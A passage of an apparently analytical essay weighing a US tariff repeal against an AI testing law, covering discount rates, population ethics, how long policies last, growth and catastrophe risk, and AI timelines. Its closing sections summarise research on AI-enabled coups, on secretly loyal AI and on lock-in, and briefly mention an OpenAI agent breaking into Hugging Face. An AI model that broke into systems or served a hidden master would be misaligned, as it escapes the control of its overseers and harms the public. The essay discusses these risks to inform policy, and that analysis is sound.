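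Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5% but admit that good evidence on it is scarce. They recommend that officials appraising projects for later generations also publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can debate fairness openly.

### Official rates

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to agencies on appraising regulations. The 2003 version directs them to use discount rates of 3% and 7%, as the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, noted in its comments on a proposed revision. The 3% rate approximates the rate at which society trades present for future consumption, and the 7% rate approximates the return on private investment that a regulation might displace. For effects on later generations, agencies may also run the analysis at a lower but still positive rate.

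The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, notes that OMB had proposed a default rate of 1.7% and settled on 2%. The new version was to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and other final rules from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's 2023 note of the same name. On January 31, 2025, Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. So US agencies again use 3% and 7%, although Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still argues for an update, with some caveats. He was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft. (OMB (2026) also publishes a yearly set of rates for leases and cost-effectiveness studies, which do not apply to regulation.)

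Britain, by contrast, has lowered its discount rate. Its rates come from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the manual that departments must follow when they propose significant spending and also use for regulations. Until last autumn the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75, and 2.5% from year 76 to the 125-year limit. The Treasury announced the cut in September 2026 and revised the manual on October 28. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that the headline rate is now 3%, and that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

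The review recommended this schedule:

| Type of project | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% | No set rate |
| Social insurance | 1.5% | 1% | 0.75% | No set rate |

Each rate applies only within its own band of years, so a benefit in year 50 is discounted at 3% for 30 years and at 2.5% for the other 20. Beyond 125 years, the result is so sensitive to tiny changes in the rate that Freeman and Groom would abandon standard rates and analyse the effects on welfare directly.

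The standard 3% discount rate includes one percentage point for risk. The Treasury used to explain that point mainly as an allowance for catastrophe. *Discounting for Environmental Accounts* (2016), by the same two economists, defended its size on different grounds. They now justify it on the grounds that the benefits of most projects tend to arrive when people are already well off and need them least. A new road, for example, carries more traffic in a boom.

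Social insurance projects, such as Freeman and Groom's example of pandemic preparedness, have the opposite pattern. They do little in a normal year and a great deal in a terrible one, so Freeman and Groom subtract half a point from the discount rate where they would otherwise add one. A law to prevent AI disasters seems to qualify for the lower rate if the disaster would leave people poorer than they are now. If AI first made everyone rich and then cost them a tenth of their income, preventing that loss would help people who were already well off, and the argument for a low rate would mostly disappear.

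### Uncertainty about the rate

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave a general reason for using lower discount rates for the more distant future. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7% for ever, with equal probability. To find the expected present value, people should average the present values at the two rates, rather than average the rates and use 4%.

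| $1,000 due in | At 1% | At 7% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $905 | $508 | $707 | 3.5% |
| 50 years | $608 | $34 | $321 | 2.3% |
| 100 years | $370 | $1 | $185 | 1.7% |
| 200 years | $137 | less than 1 cent | $68 | 1.4% |

At 4%, the payment due in 100 years would be worth only about $20. This adds so little to the average that the result is about half the value at the low rate.

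The argument holds only if the uncertainty persists. If the rate were drawn afresh each year, good and bad years would offset each other and the effective rate would stay at 3.9%. Christian Gollier, a French economist, also pointed out a puzzle. If the same two rates are used to calculate what $1 invested today will be worth in 100 years, the average is $435, equivalent to a rate of 6.3%. Gollier and Weitzman later resolved this together. A low return tends to go with a poor future, in which an extra dollar does more good, and once analysts allow for that, both calculations give a declining rate.

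How far the discount rate declines is an empirical question. Freeman and Groom tested the idea on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to lower the rate much. Their rate falls by three-quarters of a percentage point over 100 years, much less than in the two-rate example, and this fall comes from the possibility that growth settles at a persistently lower level.

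### The break-even with discounting

The table applies discounting to p, the cut in risk that package B needs to match package A. It uses the same invented inputs as before and assumes that the ten duty-free years from the tariff repeal come first.

| Discount rate | Break-even p if both start now | Break-even p if B's benefits start 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
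| 2% | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 3% | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 7% | 1.5 points | 5.7 points |

In the example with three equally likely cases, the law that cuts the risk by 0.37 points beats the repeal without discounting, but loses to it at every positive discount rate in the table.

Delaying the start of B's benefits by 20 years nearly doubles the break-even at 3% and almost quadruples it at 7%. The far future matters little by comparison at these rates. If the loss lasted 1,000 years instead of 100, the undiscounted break-even would fall by a factor of ten, but the break-even at 3% would fall only from 0.81 points to 0.77. Anyone who accepts an official rate therefore has more reason to study when AI's effects will begin than whether they will last for centuries. The first column matches the forecast of the company heads who expect AGI before 2030. A sceptic who expects it in the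 2040s could agree with them on everything else and still need about twice as large a cut in risk at 3%.

Using the review's standard schedule instead of a flat 3% discount rate makes hardly any difference, because the schedule's rate doesn't drop until year 31. Reclassifying the law matters more. If package B counts as social insurance and package A as a standard project, the break-even is about 0.45 points.

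These figures hold GDP constant. A tenth of GDP is a bigger sum in a richer economy, so if GDP grows by 1.5% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the present value of the loss falls by only about 1.5% a year. The break-even is then about 0.5 points, or 0.7 with the 20-year delay. If the tariff would have expired in mid-2030 anyway, the break-even at 3% drops back to about 0.3 points, even with constant GDP.

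### People who might never exist

A discount rate reduces the weight given to people who will live later. Extinction raises another question, because no one would live after it. That question belongs to *population ethics*, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, added up over everyone who ever lives. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 100 million people are born each year for the next 1,000 years. Extinction now would kill about eight billion people and prevent 100 billion lives. A policy that cut the probability of extinction by one in a million would, on average, save 8,000 people alive today and allow 100,000 future lives, which also count on the total view.

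Only δ reduces that second figure. The growth term describes how the value of money falls as people get richer, which is why the British manual used to discount health at 1.5% when it discounted most other things at 3.5%. The 100 billion future people count as about 20 billion if δ is 0.5%, and as five billion, fewer than the people alive today, if δ is 2%.

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony, and this judgment is the best support for the total view. Not creating the child would not make it better off in any ordinary sense, since there would be no child, yet the misery of the life is a reason not to create it. If so, it is hard to see why the happiness of a good life is not a reason to create it. But the total view also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely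 worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

*Person-affecting views* hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The view is attractive because every moral complaint belongs to someone. If humanity dies out, the people who die lose a great deal, but nobody is deprived by never being born. Someone who holds this view therefore counts only the 8,000. That may still justify a lot of spending, which analysts can test using the value of a statistical life.

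A bad regime that lasts is a different case, because people would be alive to suffer under it. Suppose advanced AI helped a government make itself permanent, and its subjects were poor and unfree for 1,000 years. This is harder to condemn on a person-affecting view than it seems, because of what Parfit named the *non-identity problem*. The regime would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations, the people living under it would never have been born without it. If their lives are worth living, none of them can claim that the regime made them worse off.

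Most defenders of person-affecting views agree that creating lives under the regime is wrong if those lives would be worse than not existing. If the lives would be bad but still worth living, the regime is still wrong on a *wide* person-affecting view, because the people living under it would be worse off than whoever would have lived otherwise. Other defenders point out that the rulers of 2200 would be wronging subjects who already exist by then. The wide view seems the most useful for policy, since it also explains why it is wrong to leave later people a ruined climate.

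The break-even sum counts only economic losses, so it can be used unchanged under both the total view and the wide view, but it must be adjusted for a *narrow* view, which counts only people already born. If the share of the population already born falls steadily to zero over 80 years, the century of losses counts as 40 years, and the gain from the tariff repeal shrinks slightly. The undiscounted break-even then rises from 0.3 points to about 0.7, close to the result of discounting everyone at 3%.

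## How long the effects of trade and economic policy last

The break-even calculation assumed that package A, the tariff repeal, would bring ten extra duty-free years, each worth 0.3% of GDP. Both numbers were invented, and someone who thinks economic policy shapes the long run could object that they unfairly favor package B, because they make the gain from repeal fixed and temporary. If the repeal instead made the economy grow faster, the gain would increase every year and might rival anything package B could achieve.

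### Levels and growth rates

If a policy raises output by 0.1% without changing the growth rate, the economy will still be 0.1% larger after a century than it would have been. If a policy instead raises annual growth from 1.5% to 1.6%, the economy will be about 10% larger after a century. When each year's gain is measured as a share of what GDP would have been that year, the gains over the century add up to a tenth of one year's GDP for the first policy and about five years' GDP for the second.

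Five years' GDP is half of the loss that package B guards against, so the AI testing law would have to cut the chance of that loss by 50 percentage points to match it. Even a 1% chance that the repeal raises growth this much for a century is worth 5% of a year's GDP, more than the 3% given for the whole repeal in the original calculation. People who defend AI governance by multiplying small probabilities by large stakes should apply the same reasoning to the repeal.

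In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a society should pursue the highest growth rate it can sustain, as long as it respects basic human rights. He thinks people who live later count for about as much as people alive now, so he rejects discounting their interests just because they live later. He also thinks wealth, if it includes leisure, unpaid work at home and the state of the environment, helps people get most of the things they value. Because growth compounds, he argues, a faster-growing society eventually gets so far ahead that disputes about how to weigh one person's interests against another's hardly affect which society is judged better off. His best-known illustration is that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans.

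Cowen counts protecting civilisation from collapse as part of "sustaining" growth, so his rule supports a law that prevents a catastrophe as readily as a repeal that speeds up growth. His argument supports package A only if repealing tariffs changes the growth rate, and economic theories differ on whether it does.

In Robert Solow's 1956 model, long-run growth comes from technological progress alone, so a more efficient trade policy speeds up growth only while the economy moves to a higher income path. Paul Romer's work around 1990 implied that freer trade could raise growth permanently, because a bigger market increases the reward for inventing and inventions make further inventions easier. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that rich countries had multiplied their research staff several times over without growing any faster. US growth per person has stayed near 2% a year for well over a century,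 under both very high and very low tariffs, which is evidence against tariffs having a large effect on long-run growth.

The two effects are also very hard to distinguish in data. Suppose a reform eventually makes an economy 5% larger, and the economy closes 2% of the remaining gap each year. In the first year, the reform adds 0.1 points to growth, just as a permanent growth effect of 0.1 points would. After 20 years, the economy is 1.6% larger with the reform and would be 2% larger with the permanent growth effect, a difference that any recession would hide. The difference becomes clear only after several decades, and by then many other things have changed. After a century, the gains are 4.3% and 10%.

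### Does openness raise growth?

Most of the evidence comes from poorer countries that opened their markets after 1950. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported in 1995 that open developing economies had grown by about 4.5% a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and closed ones by 0.7%. They counted a country as closed if it failed any one of five tests. Five years later, Francisco Rodríguez and Dani Rodrik showed that almost all the statistical power came from two of these tests: a black market in foreign currency with prices far above the official rate, and a state monopoly on major exports. Tariffs contributed very little. A government that fails either of those two tests usually mismanages much else besides trade.

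Romain Wacziarg and Karen Horn Welch (2008) found that between 1950 and 1998, countries grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster after liberalising trade than before. This effect is large but need not be permanent. After ten years of such growth, an economy would be 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, and growth could then return to its old rate. Davide Furceri and his colleagues studied tariffs in 151 countries from 1963 to 2014 and found that a rise of about 3.6 percentage points reduced output by 0.4% after five years. Kevin O'Rourke (2000) found the opposite correlation among ten countries between 1875 and 1914, with higher-tariff countries growing faster.

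For the United States today, a level effect is a much safer assumption than a lasting growth effect. Most of the reforms behind the large growth estimates opened economies that had been nearly closed, whereas US tariffs average about 7% of the value of imports. But there is still a small chance of a lasting growth effect, and as the 1% example shows, that chance could account for most of the repeal's expected value.

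### What the 2025–26 tariffs cost

Estimates of the cost of the recent US tariffs range from roughly nothing to more than 6% of GDP. The lowest figures describe the short run. Pablo Fajgelbaum and Amit Khandelwal estimate in a Brookings paper, summarised for Reuters by Lawder (2026), that the net effect of the 2025 tariffs was between a gain of 0.1% of GDP and a loss of 0.13%. A gain is possible because the United States buys so much that its tariffs can lead foreign sellers to lower their prices.

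York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, regularly update their estimate of the long-run losses from US tariffs. In September 2026 they estimated losses of 0.4% of GDP and the equivalent of 345,000 full-time jobs. In their model, tariffs lower the real return to work, so people work less, and businesses then invest less because there is less labour to use their equipment. Before the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February, the Tax Foundation had estimated a long-run GDP loss of 0.7%, including the effects of foreign retaliation, according to Mint's *Trump's tariffs cost households $1,000 in 2025, set to rise to $1,300*.

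The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in June 2025 that the tariffs would leave GDP 0.6% lower by 2035. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs Likely to Lower Income and GDP but Improve Budget Deficit* explains that this figure combines a loss from lower investment and productivity with a gain from tariff revenue, which reduces federal borrowing and frees money for private investment. CBS News reported the CBO's estimate as a cut of 0.06 percentage points a year, which adds up to the same 0.6% over ten years. A yearly figure in a headline can therefore describe a change in the level of GDP spread over a decade.

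The largest estimate comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Economic Effects of President Trump's Tariffs* (Boller, Carmody and colleagues, 2025) projects that if the tariffs of April 8, 2025 stayed in place, GDP would be only 0.4% to 0.6% lower in 2030 but 5.1% to 6.3% lower by 2054. Kent Smetters, who directs the group, gave a lower figure of about 2.5% over 30 years in an interview published the day before the Court's ruling (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Trump's tariffs are a 'dirty tax'*).

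| Estimate | Tariffs covered | Change in GDP | Main reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boller and colleagues, April 2025 | Those of April 8, 2025 | −5.1% to −6.3% by 2054 | Foreigners buy fewer US assets, so Americans fund more of the debt |
| CBO, June 2025 | Those in place by mid-May 2025 | −0.6% by 2035 | Lower investment and productivity, partly offset by lower borrowing |
| Smetters, February 2026 | Those in place before the ruling | About −2.5% over 30 years | Less efficient companies and dearer debt |
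| Tax Foundation figures in Mint, February 2026 | The same, plus retaliation | −0.7% in the long run | Lower returns to work |
| York and Durante, September 2026 | Those in force or scheduled | −0.4% in the long run | Lower returns to work |

The tariffs changed between the first estimate and the last. According to Krugman's *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, the rates announced in April 2025 would have raised the average tax on imports to about 20%, roughly the level under the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, but court defeats, exemptions and workarounds have since brought it down to about 7%. This change can't explain why one of the two February 2026 estimates is more than three times the other, because they cover nearly the same tariffs.

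Models of tariffs differ mainly over foreign capital. In the Penn Wharton model, when tariffs reduce imports, foreigners have fewer dollars to spend on American assets, including government bonds. American households then have to buy more of those bonds, which leaves them less to invest in factories and machines. The capital stock ends up 10% to 12% smaller by 2054, even though the tariff revenue makes the federal debt about a tenth smaller. A corporate tax increase that raised the same revenue would reduce GDP by only 1%, because it wouldn't drive foreign savings away.

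York and Durante reject the first step, arguing that the trade deficit depends on how much Americans save and invest, so tariffs can't shrink it permanently. If imports and exports fall together, foreigners need not buy fewer American assets on balance, and most of the Penn Wharton loss disappears. The US trade deficit fell by only $2.1 billion in 2025, which supports their view, although importers distorted that year's figures by stocking up before the duties began. Their own estimate is probably too low because, as they acknowledge, it leaves out the direct cost of tariffs on machinery and the productivity lost when workers move into protected industries. A long-run loss of between 0.4% and 1% of GDP from the current tariffs seems more likely than one of several percent.

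The difference greatly affects the comparison with AI governance. If Boller and colleagues were right, leaving the April 2025 tariffs in place would have led to losses totaling about half a year's GDP by 2054. This total assumes that losses change linearly between the years they report. Package B would then have to cut the chance of its loss by five percentage points to be worth as much as repealing those tariffs. The Supreme Court removed most of them after about ten months. Tax Foundation (2026) estimated that the emergency tariffs alone would have cut long-run GDP by 0.3%.

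York and Durante estimate the long-run cost of the July 2026 duties, the only ones that package A repeals, at 0.1% of GDP, which lowers the break-even to 0.1 points. The gain from repeal could be even smaller, because the long-run loss takes years to build up and ending the duties early would mostly avoid the smaller losses of the first years.

None of these estimates includes the proposed higher tariffs on 14 trading partners. Goldman Sachs expects them to raise the average US tariff from 7.8% to 9.2%, according to an AP figure relayed in the newsletter *Trump's Newest Tariffs, Explained* (hrnews1, 2026). They would also undermine package A. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination* (2026) explains that the July duties would count towards the new rates, so a 15% rate would add 2.5 points to a July duty of 12.5%. If Congress then repealed only the July duty, the new tariff would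 presumably rise to the full 15% and importers would pay the same as before.

### How long policies stay in force

The ten extra duty-free years were the other invented input. Charities that fund political campaigns have often assumed that winning a vote brings a policy forward by only about five years, because it would have passed soon anyway. Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, tested that assumption in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He tracked what happened to more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900.

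Freitas-Groff used a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. He took votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. Comparing all policies that passed with all that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive. But a policy that wins 50.2% of the vote is about as popular as one that wins 49.8%, and rain on polling day could have reversed the results. If the narrow winners are much more likely to be in force decades later, passing must have made the difference.

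After 100 years, just under 80% of policies that narrowly passed are in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies pass in the following years or decades, but the gap then mostly stops narrowing. It is over 40 percentage points after 20 years and still about 40 after a century. Freitas-Groff extrapolates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years to its time in force on average, but this estimate depends on what happens after the period his data cover.

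His explanation is that people stop paying attention. A subject reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back to normal. Most outcomes last because nobody makes the effort to repeal the laws that passed or revive the proposals that failed. He found no sign that voters come to favor a policy once it is in force or that policies build their own support. Policies that affected more people directly, or that had more press coverage before the campaign, persisted somewhat less, as this explanation predicts. The size of a policy's effect on the state budget made no difference. The gap grew when he dropped policies that had arguably become obsolete, so forgotten laws do not explain the result.

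The study has limits, some of which Freitas-Groff points out. It covers close votes, and his simulations suggest that for policies with more than 55% support, the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller, since those policies would probably pass later anyway. He has too few cases to say much about any one kind of policy. He also counts only whether a policy or some version of it is in force, so he could miss cases where supporters of a failed proposal got what they wanted in another way. His samples of Congressional laws and foreign referendums show a similar pattern, but they are much smaller and cover a shorter time.

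He found that when lawmakers can adjust a policy by degrees, the losing side often gets a weaker version later. He saw hints of this in Congress and in votes on taxes, where the effect of the original decision may eventually disappear. The finding bears directly on tariffs, which are taxes that a president can raise or lower a few points at a time. York and Durante count more than 50 changes in US tariff policy since January 2025. Tariffs are also prominent, and prominent policies persist less. A law on independent testing might last longer because there is less room to compromise on whether testers exist at all, though AI is also a prominent subject at the moment.

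Some evidence points the other way. President Biden kept most of the tariffs that Trump had imposed on China in his first term. Joseph Steinberg of the University of Toronto and several co-authors have inferred from the pattern of trade how long businesses expected those tariffs to last. *Credibility is Trade Policy* (Steinberg 2026) reports that businesses expected the tariffs to be short-lived while Trump was in office, but expected them to persist by the time Biden left. On Steinberg's measure, the expected future tariff on China rose more under Biden, who changed little, than under Trump.

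The next table gives the break-even for package B, in percentage points, for different combinations of yearly gain and extra duty-free years. The 3.5-year figure is based on the July duties otherwise lapsing in 2030, and the 10-year figure comes from the original calculation. The 45-year figure is what a narrow referendum win would add over a century if the gap averaged 45 points. All results are illustrative and undiscounted.

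| Yearly gain from the repeal | 3.5 extra years | 10 extra years | 45 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.035 points | 0.1 points | 0.45 points |
| 0.3% of GDP | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 1.35 points |
| 1% of GDP | 0.35 points | 1 point | 4.5 points |

The top-left entry seems most accurate for these duties. The bottom-right entry would suit a deep reform that Congress enacted and then did not revisit.

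### When a law outlives its effects

How long a policy stays in force can differ greatly from how long its effects last. The Smoot-Hawley Act is an example. It raised already high US tariffs in June 1930, and several trading partners retaliated. Kris Mitchener, Kevin O'Rourke and Kirsten Wandschneider found that this retaliation reduced US exports to those countries by about 30%. Congress reacted in 1934 by giving the president power to negotiate lower tariffs. Tariffs then fell over a long period that lasted until Trump's first term, or until April 2025 by Krugman's reckoning.

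The tariff rates that Congress set in the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930 were still holding back trade half a century later, although almost nobody was paying them. They remain law and apply to the few countries that lack normal trade relations with the United States. China got normal rates in 1980, but Washington could have withdrawn them, and Steinberg and his co-authors estimate that businesses put the chance of that at about 60% at first and below 10% by the late 1990s. Selling abroad takes heavy investment that pays off slowly, so exporters built up their trade only gradually as the threat receded. Part of the surge in Chinese exports after 2001 was a delayed response to this change.

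The same reasoning weakens package A. If importers expect the next president to bring the duties back, they won't build new supply chains around a repeal, and much of the long-run gain will never arrive. According to Steinberg, nearly all the tariff changes in postwar US data were temporary ones of this kind, and trade responded to them much less than it did to rare, lasting reforms. (He also finds that when trade responds more strongly to tariffs, conventional formulas imply smaller gains from a given liberalisation, because a strong response means that buyers can easily find substitutes at home.)

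### Trade, war and the distant past

If trade policy has very long-lasting effects, one likely way is by changing the risk of war. Liberals have long argued that countries that trade have more to lose by fighting. The usual counterexample is 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite being among each other's best customers. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) found that between 1950 and 2000, two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely if they traded a lot with everyone else. A country with many suppliers depends less on any one of them. By that logic, repealing duties on 60 economies at once gives the United States more to lose from a war with China but also more alternatives to Chinese goods, so the net effect on the risk of war is unclear.

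The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that expectations about future trade matter more than its current volume. Leaders who depend on foreign goods and expect to lose access to them may decide to fight while they still can. He interprets Japan's path to war in 1941 as a response to closing markets and finally to an American oil embargo. Nobody can say how much the Smoot-Hawley tariff contributed to the war, because the Depression, Britain's turn to imperial trade and Japan's own invasion of China also helped close those markets.

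A small effect on the risk of war would change the comparison. Suppose a great-power war would cause as large a loss as the one package B guards against. A repeal that cut the chance of such a war by 0.3 percentage points would then be worth twice as much as in the original calculation, and one that raised it by 0.3 points would be worth nothing. There is no good estimate of the size of this effect, or even of whether repeal would raise or lower the risk.

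Economic historians have looked for lasting effects more directly, by comparing places today with different histories. Melissa Dell found in 2010 that households in parts of Peru where Spain had forced men to work in the mines until 1812 consumed about a quarter less than households just outside those areas. Nathan Nunn found that African countries that lost more people to the slave trades are poorer now. Réka Juhász (2018) studied Napoleon's blockade of Britain, a trade shock that accidentally protected French industry for a decade or so. The French regions most shielded from British yarn built more mechanised spinning mills and kept them after the wars ended. Those regions had higher industrial output per person for at least half a century, but the effect faded in the second half of the nineteenth century.

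Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, thinks much of this research mistakes the effects of geography for those of history. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, soil, language and income, so 100 districts don't provide 100 independent pieces of evidence. If rich districts cluster in the north and some old institution did too, the two will be correlated whether or not either caused the other, and standard tests will greatly overstate how certain the correlation is. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. For most of the studies, the noise often explained modern outcomes better than the real history did. In a follow-up covering 25 studies, he added simple controls for location, and the estimated effects typically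 fell by more than half.

Some results hold up against Kelly's criticism, and it doesn't apply to Freitas-Groff's work, which compares close votes rather than neighbouring regions. But it removes much of the support for the claim that economic shocks usually have effects that last for centuries. Researchers also tend to study past events whose effects are still visible, so even the sound results are a poor guide to how long the effects of an ordinary tariff last.

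### Growth and the risk of catastrophe

Economic policy could also affect the long-run future by changing the chance that humanity survives. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell study this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, technology makes people richer but also affects the *hazard rate*, the chance in each year of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. They give two reasons to expect faster progress to make such a catastrophe less likely.

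Speeding up growth can raise the risk of catastrophe in the near term, but it usually lowers the chance that one ever happens, for two reasons. First, faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. If humanity needs 50 years to get through such a period, at a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance falls to about 4.9%. Second, richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose if the future disappears, so they will give up more consumption for safety. If governments act on those preferences, the hazard rate rises at first and then falls as technology advances. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows the same path as countries develop.

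Whether going faster reduces the total risk depends on what causes the danger. If the risk comes from living with a technology, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons, spending less time at that stage helps. If each new invention carries a one-off risk, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk for half as many years, so the total stays the same. If haste makes inventions more dangerous, because there is too little time to test them, going faster can raise the total. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that their conclusion would reverse if policy were bad enough or if speed increased the danger enough. Many supporters of AI testing laws think both conditions hold today.

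Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts numbers on a similar question, whether the world would be better off if science paused for a year. A pause would delay gains in income and health, but also tools that could let someone engineer a pandemic. Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, took his estimates of that danger from a 2022 forecasting tournament. He finds that the benefits of science clearly exceed the expected harm from pandemics if he leaves out the possibility that civilisation ends. Once he includes it, the answer depends on how much the long-run future is worth and on whose forecasts he uses. The specialists' median estimate for extinction by an engineered pathogen before 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.01% for the superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. This hundredfold disagreement prevents the model from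 settling whether science should go faster, but the model does help identify the extinction risk as a key estimate to debate.

Both models concern the pace of technology, which a tariff on furniture or shoes barely affects. If the July duties cost 0.1% of GDP and the economy grows by 1.5% a year, repealing them brings each level of income forward by about 24 days. If repeal also brought safer technology forward by 24 days, which is a generous assumption, then at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year it would lower the chance of catastrophe by about one in 15,000. If faster development makes technology more dangerous, repeal could instead raise the risk slightly. Tariffs on computer chips are different because they can change how fast companies develop AI.

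## The argument that AI governance matters more for the long run

Even a deep trade reform usually makes a country richer without changing who rules it or whether its people survive. Those who put AI first think that AI could change both. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda written at Oxford, describes two routes from AI to the long-run future. AI might cause human extinction, or it might alter the course of a civilisation that survives. The case for ranking AI governance above trade policy then has five premises:

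1. Advanced AI may arrive within decades.
2. Its arrival could fix outcomes for a very long time.
3. Choices that people make before and during its arrival affect which outcome follows.
4. Public policy can improve those choices in expectation.
5. Trade measures have no channel of comparable reach.

Nobody has to be certain of these premises, because doubt about one only lowers the expected value of acting on all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives within 30 years, a 20% chance that it then causes a lasting loss that better choices would have prevented, and that the AI testing law, package B, removes 1% of that risk. The law then cuts the chance of the loss by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.1 percentage points. If the loss is again 10% of GDP for a century, this is below the original break-even of 0.3 points but nearly three times the 0.035-point break-even that seemed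 most accurate for the July 2026 duties. Someone who halves all three numbers gets 0.0125 points and should prefer the tariff repeal under either break-even, while someone who doubles them gets 0.8 points and should prefer the law.

### When advanced AI might arrive

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later found a flaw in its method that had raised recent estimates by up to a fifth. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

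Most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear test of success, which much professional work lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they fit a common complaint that AI systems are better at carrying out instructions than at judging what is worth doing.

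Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. In July 2026, the roughly 1,900 people answering a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that there was about a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

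Part of the gap comes from definitions. Metaculus uses a fixed list of tests, while the institute's panel considered AI that outperforms nine professionals in ten in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder to achieve. Clark also works for a company whose value depends on fast progress. But even the slower forecasts support the premise, though forecasts this far ahead may not be accurate. The experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), not far below the 50% used in the calculation above. The disagreement matters more for discounting, because a 20-year delay nearly doubles the break-even figure at a 3% discount rate.

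### How an outcome could become permanent

Extinction is permanent, but bad governments have always ended eventually, because rulers die, officials defect and children grow up with other ideas. Anyone who thinks AI could make a regime last for thousands of years has to explain what would keep these things from ending it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest how AI might remove each weakness. A regime cannot be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it might give its AI systems values that never change. It could also use AI to watch its citizens far more closely and shape what their children believe. AI might also let rival powers make binding commitments that last indefinitely. If those powers formed a world government, it would face no competing states, and its constitution could last for an extremely long time. MacAskill and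 Moorhouse add that surveillance, despite its dangers, could help catch bioterrorists or people planning a coup.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might gain such power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and the officials who keep a country running, and enough refusals can defeat one. If AI systems do those jobs, whoever commands the systems needs far fewer people to cooperate. The paper warns about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI secretly trained to serve him, and a few insiders having much more capable systems than everybody else.

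*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how AI could make an institution's aims permanent. Computers can copy information exactly and correct errors in the copies, so an institution could preserve its founders' aims in great detail. AI systems that shared those aims could apply them to new cases, while others checked for drift and restored the original aims. Copies kept in many places would survive local disasters. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for at least millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that this would be technically feasible.

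Their argument assumes that somebody can give an AI system lasting values. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face suggests that developers can't yet do this reliably. If they never learn to, a dictator will have trouble making his rule permanent, but humans will be more likely to lose control to the AI systems themselves.

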